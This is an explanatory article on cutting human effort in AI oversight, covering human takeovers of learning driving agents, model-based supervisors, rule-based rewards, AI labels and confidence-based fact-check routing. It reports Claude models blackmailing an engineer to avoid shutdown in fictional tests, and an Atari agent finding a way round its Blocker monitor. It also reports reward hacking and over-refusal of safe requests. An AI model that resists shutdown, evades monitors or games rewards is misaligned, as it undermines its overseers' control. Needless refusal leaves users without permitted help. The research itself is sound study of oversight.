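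The DeepMind algorithm avoids part of this problem because it selects pairs of answers but still asks for a choice on every prompt, so it covers every subject in the prompt collection. However, its 100 networks all use the same internal representation of each answer, which the main part of the reward model produces. If that representation doesn't capture what makes an answer dangerous, all 100 may make the same mistake. A dangerous answer that the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts is also unlikely to be among the 16.

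Having people check random items is an inefficient remedy when harm is rare. If a million adverts include 2,000 of the new scams, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about two.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model's risk scores influence how likely an item is to be sampled, but a low score doesn't exclude it. The prevalence calculation then corrects for the uneven chances by weighting each item. For example, a risky-looking item with a one in ten chance of selection counts as 10 items, while a safe-looking one with a one in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. A language model labels the sample using instructions that experts have reviewed, and the developers keep checking its labels against a trusted set. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

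The correction makes the estimate right on average, but any single sample can still miss a hidden problem. If all 2,000 scam adverts look safe to the model, the sample will contain two of them on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. But finding even one could help experts find more. Once an expert labels it harmful and developers retrain the model on it, the model may label some similar adverts harmful and others benign, and Google's method would then send the conflicting pairs to experts.

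## Taking over from a learning driver

With active selection, software determines when to request feedback from a person. This is risky in a car that is learning to drive, because software that fails to detect a danger won't request help. The usual alternative is a takeover, in which a supervisor watches the car and takes control when it is about to make a mistake. A takeover can prevent a crash, and it also shows the learning program, or agent, what it should have done. Most of the supervisors were real people, but nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where a lapse of attention couldn't injure anyone.

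### Handing the watching to a model

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a model could learn to supervise an agent in place of a person. Their agents played three Atari games, each with one outcome defined as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic moves before they took effect. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions, then replaced the researcher and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

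Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker supervised the agent, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. Penalising the agent without blocking it made catastrophes rare but never stopped them. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad a catastrophe was until it caused another.

The Blocker failed in Road Runner. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from one every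 500 frames to one every 10,000. This was a large improvement for so little work, but it didn't eliminate the deaths.

Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the human time:

watching time = time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Examples came that often because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The Blocker therefore takes more human time to train when the agent is safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the estimate is at least a year of watching.

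### What a car learns from a takeover

A person who takes the wheel gives the agent more information than one who only blocks its moves, because the agent can also learn from how the person drives. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) presents HACO, a method that uses this information and also trains the agent to need fewer takeovers.

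The supervisor sits at a steering wheel in front of MetaDrive, a driving simulator whose roads contain traffic, cones and warning triangles. When a crash seems likely, the supervisor presses a paddle beside the wheel, drives out of danger and hands back control. At every step of the takeover, the software records what the supervisor did and what the agent would have done.

The agent learns a value function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation, without receiving a score for good driving. Training makes this function rate the human supervisor's actions above the agent's own. Training also passes these values back to earlier steps, so the agent learns to prefer actions that lead to situations where it drives as the supervisor would. While the supervisor does not intervene, training encourages the agent to vary its actions, since the lack of intervention suggests that its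 driving is acceptable.

These two parts alone would teach the agent to drive towards the edge of the road, because that makes the person take over, and the person's driving has a high value. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the agent drove straight towards the edge and failed every test.

### The penalty for needing help

The penalty depends on how much the agent's action differs from the person's:

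penalty = 1 − (a · h) / (|a| × |h|)

Here a is the agent's action and h is the person's. Each is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, for steering and throttle, where negative throttle means braking. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two actions point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposites. Suppose the agent steers right and accelerates, with the action (0.6, 0.8).

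| What the person does | Steering and throttle | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steers a little harder and accelerates a little less | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 |
| Steers the same way but brakes | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.28 |
| Steers left and brakes | (−0.6, −0.8) | 2.00 |

The agent receives the penalty only at the first step of a takeover, because its action then apparently made the person step in. A second value function estimates the total penalty the agent can expect in future, which also discourages earlier actions that tend to lead to a takeover.

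The simpler option, a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, can punish the agent for the right action. People take time to react, so the agent may already be steering away from the obstacle when the supervisor presses the paddle. An agent trained with the fixed penalty learned to stay parked at the starting point. The cosine formula gives only a small penalty if the agent and the supervisor are doing nearly the same thing when the supervisor takes over.

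The cosine does not depend on how strong an action is. If the agent brakes gently at (0, −0.1) and the person takes over to brake as hard as possible at (0, −1), the penalty is zero even though the agent needed help. The agent can still learn to brake harder, because the first value function gives the person's action a higher value.

### Fifty minutes of supervision

Training with HACO took about 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps. The person controlled the car for 8,316 of those steps (28%), or about 14 minutes, and watched for the other 36. The table compares the result with that of the best agent trained without a person, which learned from a hand-written reward with a collision penalty.

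| | With a person (HACO) | Without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Collisions during training | 30 | 2,768 |
| Test drives that reached the destination | 83% | 82% |
| Collisions per test drive | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Human supervision reduced collisions during training by a factor of 92, mostly because training was shorter. The supervised car had one collision per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.8 without supervision, and needed 33 times fewer steps. The per-step comparison somewhat understates the person's effect, because the unsupervised agent's average includes later steps, when it had presumably become a better driver. Even with someone at the wheel ready to intervene, the car had a collision about every 100 seconds.

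Takeovers were also a much better use of human time than ordinary demonstrations. Three methods that learned from an hour of recorded human driving reached the destination in 1% to 13% of test drives, while the person who recorded the driving reached it 98% of the time.

HACO's agent also learned from its supervisor to drive slowly and to give way often at junctions, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), short for "human as AI mentor", Huang, Sheng and colleagues later added a second penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car, for example by braking suddenly.

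### When people take over less often

Li and colleagues also asked supervisors to take over less often and drive for longer each time. The agent's success rate fell from 83% to 39.7%. The agent is penalized only for the first step of each takeover, so it receives fewer penalties when takeovers are fewer and longer. The result comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't report how many steps the person drove. It therefore shows how taking over less often affects the success rate, which may differ from the effect of driving less.

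An earlier experiment found no such trade-off. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) had 40 people guide a learning car in a simulator, either continuously or intermittently. Participants controlled 25% of the steps in the continuous mode and 14.9% in the intermittent mode. The cars trained in the two modes ended up performing about equally well, and participants said in a survey that they preferred the workload of the intermittent mode.

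One likely reason for the disagreement is that Wu and colleagues' car also received an automatic reward, so it could learn from its own driving when nobody corrected it. HACO's agent learns what good driving is only from the takeovers. Reducing the supervisor's effort may therefore harm learning only a little when developers can write a decent reward function but much more when they can't, and they often need human feedback because they can't write one.

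### Stress and time at the wheel

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), first published in 2023, simplifies HACO. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), Peng, Mo and colleagues assign a value of +1 to each action the person takes and −1 to the action the agent would have taken. Training then spreads these values to the steps where nobody intervened. Half of each training batch comes from takeovers, so that the agent doesn't forget them as they become rarer.

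The agent also stopped adding random variation to its actions. Supervisors had reported excessive fatigue from watching and correcting a jittery car, so Peng and colleagues asked about workload directly, which few studies of takeovers do. Five students who had tried several methods rated each one for stress from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning they felt more relaxed. The table shows their ratings alongside results from MetaDrive with a keyboard. HG-DAgger and IWR are older methods that train the agent to imitate what people do during takeovers.

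| Method | Steps under human control | Relaxation score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 76% | 3.2 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 79% | 4.5 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 48% | 2.3 | 13.9% |
| PVP | 37% | 4.7 | 85.7% |

Supervisors found IWR almost as relaxing as PVP, even though it had the largest share of steps under human control. HACO had one of the smallest shares but was the most stressful of the four methods. Driving most of the way yourself may be easier than waiting for an erratic car to swerve. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, and they also used other simulators and controls, so the columns don't match exactly. But the scores are a good reason not to treat a count of takeovers as a measure of cognitive load.

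HACO's success rate of 13.9% is also far below the 83% in the original experiment, although the two research teams overlap. This may be partly because the original used a steering wheel, while the later experiment used a keyboard, which gives much coarser control. Results from one person using one device may not transfer to another person or device.

### Missed takeovers

A bound that Peng and colleagues prove shows why watching matters so much. It limits how often the car does something the supervisor doesn't want during training:

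unwanted actions per step ≤ κ + ε × ψ

κ is the share of steps in which the agent does something wrong and the supervisor fails to intervene. ε is the supervisor's own error rate while driving, and ψ is the share of steps under the supervisor's control. Suppose κ and ε are both 1% and ψ is 40%. The bound is then 1.4%. Halving the number of steps under human control lowers it to 1.2%, while halving the number of missed errors lowers it to 0.9%. Towards the end of training, when the person hardly ever drives, almost the whole bound consists of missed errors.

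PVP assumes that the supervisor stays attentive throughout. This was easier in the experiments because sessions lasted no more than an hour, with at least three hours of rest between them. Attention tends to decline during long periods of watching, so results could differ over a full working day.

A fallback can limit the damage when a supervisor drives badly. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Huang, Sheng and Chen add a conventional driving model based on the physics of traffic flow. The software carries out whichever action it estimates is better, the person's or the model's. The car is meant to drive at least as well as the conventional model even when its supervisor is tired or distracted. Like HAIM-DRL, the method also tries to minimise takeovers, which the researchers present as a way to reduce the supervisor's cognitive load. The stress scores above suggest that cognitive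 load needs to be measured separately.

### On a real road

A team at Tianjin University has trained a real vehicle in this way. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended PVP so that the agent estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single value. This made little difference in MetaDrive, where the success rate was 83%, compared with 80% for PVP, and the person controlled about 30% of the steps with either method.

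The vehicle learned on campus roads with real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, which works out to nearly two hours and 50 minutes, though the paper gives the duration as about two hours. The driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

During the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over frequently. The takeover rate then fell until about step 50,000, when it rose sharply as the vehicle met more pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. By step 80,000, the vehicle could complete the route without help. In tests, it also handled a second route it had not trained on, which included a busy junction.

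The last 20,000 steps took about 33 minutes. If the vehicle continued to need no help, the driver spent that time watching a car that seemed able to drive itself but could still have hit people nearby. *From Learning to Mastery* acknowledges that continuous oversight is demanding, but for this experiment it reports only the takeover rate, not the driver's workload.

### Showing the supervisor what comes next

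Supervising is a strain partly because the supervisor has to guess where the car is about to go. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use software that predicts the car's path for the next second and draws it on the screen as a row of dots. The prediction assumes that the agent keeps repeating its current action. The dots are green when the path is safe and red when it leads to a collision.

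The same prediction makes each correction more useful. When the person steers left and the agent would have gone straight, the software records a preference for steering left at the current moment and at each of the next four predicted positions. This gives five training pairs for each step of a takeover instead of one.

The extra pairs assume that the person would do the same thing at all five positions. That is reasonable for four steps, or 0.4 seconds, but over a longer stretch the same turn could steer the car into a wall. In tests, looking further ahead improved results up to four steps, then began to make them worse.

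Five students trained cars in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps with each of several methods. With the predictive method, this took 12 minutes.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HACO | 63% | 11% |
| PVP | 49% | 46% |
| Predictive method | 29% | 76% |

Most of the gain probably comes from the extra pairs. When Cai and colleagues replaced the students with a simulated expert and removed the preference training, the success rate fell from 81% to 42%. They also say the display significantly reduces the supervisor's cognitive burden, but they report no measure of it, and they didn't test the display on its own.

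The display could also mislead people. The full prediction comes from running the simulator forward, which isn't possible on a real road. A simpler version, which worked nearly as well in simulation, calculates only the car's own movement and treats all other traffic as stationary. It would show a green path in front of a van that is about to pull out, and a supervisor who trusted the colours might react later than one who was watching the van.

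Two papers from November 2026 develop these ideas for robots. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the supervisor previews the robot's planned movements on an extended-reality display and can take over before a mistake happens. The robot then learns from its original demonstrations and only five episodes with corrections. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a model uses what happens just before people step in to help forecast the next correction, and what they do afterwards to help infer their goal. This also worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data. The researchers haven't yet used the forecasts to control a robot, so it is unknown whether forecasting would reduce the number of corrections.

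### Replacing the supervisor again

In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues return to the idea behind the Blocker and give software most of the supervisor's job. They trained a real robot arm on five tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. At each decision point, a scheduling program chooses who controls the arm: the learning agent, a controller that guides the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or a program built from preset movements. The scheduler learns from the results which choice works best, and it receives a small penalty for using either form of help.

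The Blocker learned from one period of human supervision and then stayed the same unless someone retrained it, whereas this scheduler keeps learning as the agent improves. It also regularly leaves the agent without automated help for a while, because otherwise it might keep using the other two controllers and never detect that the agent no longer needs them. If the agent does well, these periods become longer.

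The agent succeeded in 90% of attempts on average, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL, a method that relies on a human operator for corrections. Its human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. Some of the human effort moved to preparation, because someone has to supply the demonstrations and preset movements for each task. Robot arm tasks like these also leave more time to recover from a mistake than driving in traffic does.

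Lin and colleagues still keep human takeover as a safety backstop, so someone must be able to stop the arm. If 0.77% is the share of running time, that person would be in control for about 28 seconds in an hour and would have to watch for the rest of the hour to notice when to take over.

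## Writing rules once and having a model apply them

The Blocker learned to supervise by copying one person's decisions on thousands of game frames. Because a language model can follow written instructions, people can write down what makes an answer good or bad, have the model judge every answer by those rules, and check a sample of its judgements. Sparrow's raters also worked from written rules, but they had to apply them to each dialogue themselves. When a model applies the rules, the human work depends mostly on the number of rules and how hard they are to get right.

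### Constitutional AI

The approach comes from Anthropic, which used it to make a chatbot less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles and called them a constitution. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Training has two stages. The first begins with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to hack a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to criticise its answer and rewrite it. The new answer advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. The software repeats this four times for each request, picking a principle at random each time. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

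The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer directly without criticizing it first. Adding more principles made the answers more varied but not less harmful.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a separate model chooses the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. The label is the probability that the separate model gives to answer A being better, such as 0.7. This worked much better than rounding the labels to 0 or 1. A reward model then trains on the labels, as in ordinary RLHF.

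Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harm, but they still used a lot of human feedback. The model made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, while people made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, 43% of the total. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests by trying to bait a model into bad behaviour.

Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the human labels came from an earlier project in which workers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies that explained the model's objections. The developers had changed their minds about what they wanted, so the old labels were outdated, and replacing them would have meant collecting tens of thousands of new ones.

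### Short statements and a grader

A principle that favours the "less harmful" answer leaves the judging model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted more control, including over the tone of a refusal. At OpenAI, they wrote an example policy with three kinds of request:

- The model should comply with safe requests, including those that only mention something harmful.
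- It should refuse requests for things like malware briefly and without a lecture.
- It should respond to people who talk about harming themselves with sympathy, but without giving them methods.

They then broke the policy into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "Response contains a short apology". Rules specify which statements should be true for each kind of request. A language model called the grader reads the request, the reply and one statement, and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Mu and colleagues found that models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when applying a whole policy at once. DeepMind's human raters had also agreed more when they judged specific rules.

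The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand and reworded the grader's instructions until its answers matched theirs. The largest grader agreed with them 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, which is worse than guessing.

Counting 518 replies understates the work, because the researchers had to judge many statements about each one. If they labelled only the statements relevant to each kind of request, they made about 7,600 yes-or-no judgements, which would take about 21 hours at ten seconds each. The human-feedback baseline still took much more work, since raters scored four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts and also supplied an ideal reply.

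### Scoring one reply

Suppose a user asks for malware and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. You should be ashamed of asking." The real system checks 15 statements for requests like this. A simplified version with four statements and invented probabilities shows how the scoring works:

| Statement | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| The reply contains a short apology | 0.98 |
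| It clearly says the model can't comply | 0.97 |
| It criticises the user | 0.90 |
| It contains forbidden content | 0.01 |

The software combines these into probabilities for broader classes. An ideal refusal has the first two features and neither of the others:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.094

An unacceptable refusal criticises the user but contains nothing forbidden, so its probability is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The probability of forbidden content is 0.01. Rescaled to add up to 1, the three probabilities are 0.095, 0.895 and 0.010.

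Each class has a weight. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1 for an ideal reply, −⅓ for an unacceptable one and −1 for forbidden content. With these weights, the reply scores

0.095 × 1 − 0.895 × ⅓ − 0.010 × 1 = −0.21

If the model leaves out the second sentence and the probability of criticism falls to 0.02, the score rises to 0.95.

The training algorithm adds this score to the helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model. That model may give the malware a high score, so the weights have to be large enough to outweigh it. The helpfulness scores below are also invented.

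| Reply | Rule score | Helpfulness score | Total | Total with rule score × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 4.0 |
| Refusal that shames the user | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.4 |
| Working malware | −1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | −1.5 |

With the original weights, the malware gets the highest total. Multiplying the rule scores by four puts the replies in the right order.

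In the main experiments, Mu and colleagues had software find the weights, using synthetic examples instead of the 518 hand-labelled replies. For each request that the model should refuse, a model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with forbidden content. The software then minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + total for the worse reply − total for the better reply)

This is zero once the better reply scores at least one point higher than the other. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them.

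### Fewer refusals, but some unsafe answers

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Members of the research team then judged the versions' answers to 283 safe requests and 70 that the model should refuse, without knowing which version wrote each answer.

| Safety training | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
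| Human ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Rules and grader | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

Training with rules gave the best F1 score, an average that weights safety and the avoidance of needless refusals equally. On this set of requests, the model trained on human ratings produced about 35 more needless refusals than the one trained with rules, but about 10 fewer unsafe answers. A developer who considers an unsafe answer more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal would therefore prefer the human ratings.

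The difference in safety was larger on 790 unsafe requests from real chat logs. An automatic check found forbidden content in 4.0% of answers from the model trained with rules, 0.2% from the model trained on human ratings, and 31% from the model without safety training.

Developers can also combine rule scores with human ratings. When Mu and colleagues added the rule scores to a reward model trained on human safety ratings, a smaller model's needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points, but its unsafe answers rose from about 1% to 4%.

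### How the raters' instructions went wrong

The baseline in that table was the second model trained on human ratings. The first refused every safe request in the test, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

The raters were experienced and had detailed guidelines. For each request, they had to produce four varied replies and score them from 1 to 7. But the instructions didn't specify how often the replies to a safe request should include a bad refusal, and only a third of the safe requests had one. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety ratings had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

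Mu and colleagues noticed the problem only after training. They fixed it by adding one of about 50 listed refusals to the data for every safe request, then retraining the model.

In conversations about self-harm, some raters also preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Under the written rules, the grader checks whether the reply provides resources, and in these conversations it shouldn't provide any. People had to notice the problem before they could write such a rule, but changing the grader's instructions then affects every later judgement. With human ratings, the developer may have to discard old data, explain the new instructions to the raters and wait for new ratings.

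### The price of an AI label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at list prices from September 2023. The task was to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The model read 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, then repeated the task with the summaries in the opposite order, because models tend to favour one position. At GPT-4's prices, the two runs together cost just under $0.06. For the human label, they applied Google Cloud's charge of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words a rater had to read.

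The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts, and the work of setting up the AI labelling. For a small job, setup could matter most. If someone earning $100 an hour spends 20 hours testing instructions, the $2,000 cost cancels the saving on the first 3,300 labels.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, reported a much larger gap at Tencent. Each prompt had nine answers, which made 36 pairs to label. Labelling them cost ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per prompt with GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 with people, though the reported price of ¥6.3 per pair gives ¥227. The human labels therefore cost at least 400 times as much. But three people judged every pair, and having them rank the nine answers instead would probably have been much cheaper.

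The cheapest labels matched human judgements only 59% of the time overall, and 48% on multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues raised the overall rate to 68% by giving the model the correct answers to maths and multiple-choice questions. By the information formula, the improved labels carry nearly five times as much information and cost ¥0.03 more per prompt.

This affected the trained models. About 20 people judged answers to 240 prompts, mostly on ordinary tasks. They preferred the model trained on the cheapest labels to the original in 58% of comparisons, but found only 58% of its answers satisfactory, compared with 63% of the original's. Its answers were more detailed and better presented but contained more mistakes. When the model was trained on the improved labels, they found 65% of its answers satisfactory.

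In Lee and colleagues' study, human raters judged 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels. In a separate experiment on helpfulness, raters had no clear preference between models trained on the two kinds of label. The AI labels for harmlessness matched the human labels only about 70% of the time, so agreement with crowd workers poorly predicted how useful the labels would be.

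AI labels have since become cheaper. The table combines Lee and colleagues' token counts with OpenAI's late-2026 list prices for its GPT-6 models. The last column adds 1,000 reasoning tokens to each of the two readings because newer models often reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Cost per label | With longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $0.057 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.023 | $0.123 |
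| GPT-6 Sol | $0.0045 | $0.025 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0002 | $0.0012 |

A label from the strongest of these models can therefore cost more than the 2023 estimate if the model reasons for long enough. Even then, it costs about an eighth of the $1 that Lambert gives for a cheap human comparison.

### Rubrics for individual questions

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay. General rules can't list the facts that a good answer to a particular medical question should contain, either. An expert can instead write a rubric for that question, listing what earns or loses points, and a model can apply it to any number of answers. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct them for suggesting a wait until morning.

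Having a model apply a written rubric saves money when developers need to grade many answers to the same question, as they do in reinforcement learning. If an expert earns $100 an hour and takes half an hour to write a rubric, the rubric costs $50. Having the expert judge each answer for five minutes costs about $8.33 per answer, so the rubric is cheaper from the seventh answer on, ignoring the small cost of running the model. But each new question needs its own rubric, and the model may give no credit for a good point that the expert didn't think of.

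### Safety training without human raters

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models could learn to be safe from automatic judgements alone. "Weak supervision" here means training on cheap labels that may be wrong. The researchers first removed the existing safety training from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so that they could measure the effect of the new method.

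Other models then wrote requests designed to provoke harmful answers. One automatic judge scored the answers for safety and another for helpfulness. The software turned the scores into preference pairs and retrained the model after about every 1,000 pairs, while the attacking models learned from the requests that had worked.

The resulting models were 17% safer on a set of harmful requests than models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples, and 12% safer on a broader benchmark. They were trained on as little as one-eleventh as much data and stayed about as helpful. The difference can't be credited to the automatic labels alone, because the training requests also targeted each model's current weaknesses, while the human-labelled dataset was fixed. Automatic judges also scored the final answers, so they could have missed the same kinds of harm in training and testing.

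### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Larger models increasingly act on their own, and rules about chatbot answers may not cover what they do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Anthropic's Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

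They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. A model had written these examples, and an AI judge had removed any with bad behaviour. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Adding the AI's ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Such training is risky because a developer would see the test score improve while the model stayed about as likely to misbehave in other situations.

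Training on advice carried over better. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI advised them without having to act itself. A set about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour in the test to about 1%, and it produced the best result on the audit.

The written principles were essential here. Claude drafted each piece of advice and rewrote it to follow the relevant part of its constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

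In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents also improved audit results, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

People wrote the constitution and designed the experiments, while models wrote, filtered and rewrote the examples. The audit was also automated, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the audit doesn't cover.

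### Mistakes repeated at scale

A model that misunderstands a rule can make the same mistake every time, whereas a tired human rater might approve one bad answer and catch the next. Because the model's errors aren't independent, asking it again is unlikely to help. Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels can pass on a model's biases and that training may amplify them. For high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, they recommend treating the judgements of trained human experts as the gold standard.

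Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it favours whatever scores highly, including answers that exploit a mistake in the scoring. After too much training, Bai and colleagues' model started adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. These phrases presumably became routine because the judging model had preferred kind answers in individual comparisons.

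Human feedback has the same problem, because a reward model applies its raters' mistakes to every answer. The model that refused every safe request learned this from human ratings. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Claude's ordinary training to select good examples, and it worked worse than an AI judge with written instructions. They think it was poor at judging how an AI should behave in those dilemmas.

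The advantage of written rules is that people can read and change them. It is much easier to read 16 principles than to work out what 100,000 preference comparisons teach a model. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and the answers seemed to improve. They didn't need new human labels for this, though they did have to relabel the comparisons with the model and repeat the training.

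However, people can't tell from reading a rule how the grader will apply it. Mu and colleagues' best grader was 97% accurate at recognising forbidden content but only 83% accurate at deciding whether a reply fully complied with the request. They could measure this only because people had labelled replies by hand.

A small hand-labelled sample can also miss a rare type of reply that the grader scores too highly, and training can then make that type much more common. So it makes sense for people to check new replies during training, as well as the ones they used to tune the grader.

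## Sending uncertain fact-checks to people

When a model applies written rules, people can check a random sample of its judgements or focus on those it is least confident about. Confidence-based routing extends the second option by having people make the final decision on low-confidence items and accepting the model's answer on the rest.

Routing improves accuracy only if people judge the items they receive better than the model does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by having human raters judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Jain and colleagues treat a chatbot's false statements as a safety problem, though the sentences came from ordinary conversations and many of the errors were probably harmless.

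The 1,918 sentences came from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate.

### Fifty runs of the same fact-checker

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. It works through a sentence in the same way:

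1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It picks out the most relevant quotes.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotes, and gives the claim a verdict.
5. It labels the sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate.

Ordinary software rejects a run if a quote doesn't match the search results word for word, or if an explanation cites no evidence. This ensures that the quotes are real, but the websites they come from can still be wrong.

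The checker runs 50 times on each sentence, and on average 33 runs pass the software's checks. The most common verdict among them becomes the AI's answer, and the share of those runs that reached it becomes the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs label a sentence accurate and 13 inaccurate, the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

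The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, so answers with a confidence of about 0.7 were right roughly 70% of the time. But the score measures only how consistent the runs are. If the AI finds the same misleading website in every run, it can be wrong with a confidence of 1.

### Where people did better than the AI

The raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Jain and colleagues selected them for general competence rather than fact-checking skill. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average.

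The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, single raters on 75.1%, and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. The scoring slightly disadvantaged the raters, because it counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

The AI lost its lead when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority's verdict for those 280 and the AI's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a significant improvement on the AI alone (p = 0.012). The size of the gain follows from a simple formula:

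gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

Here it is 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the AI alone, so a lucky choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the whole result.

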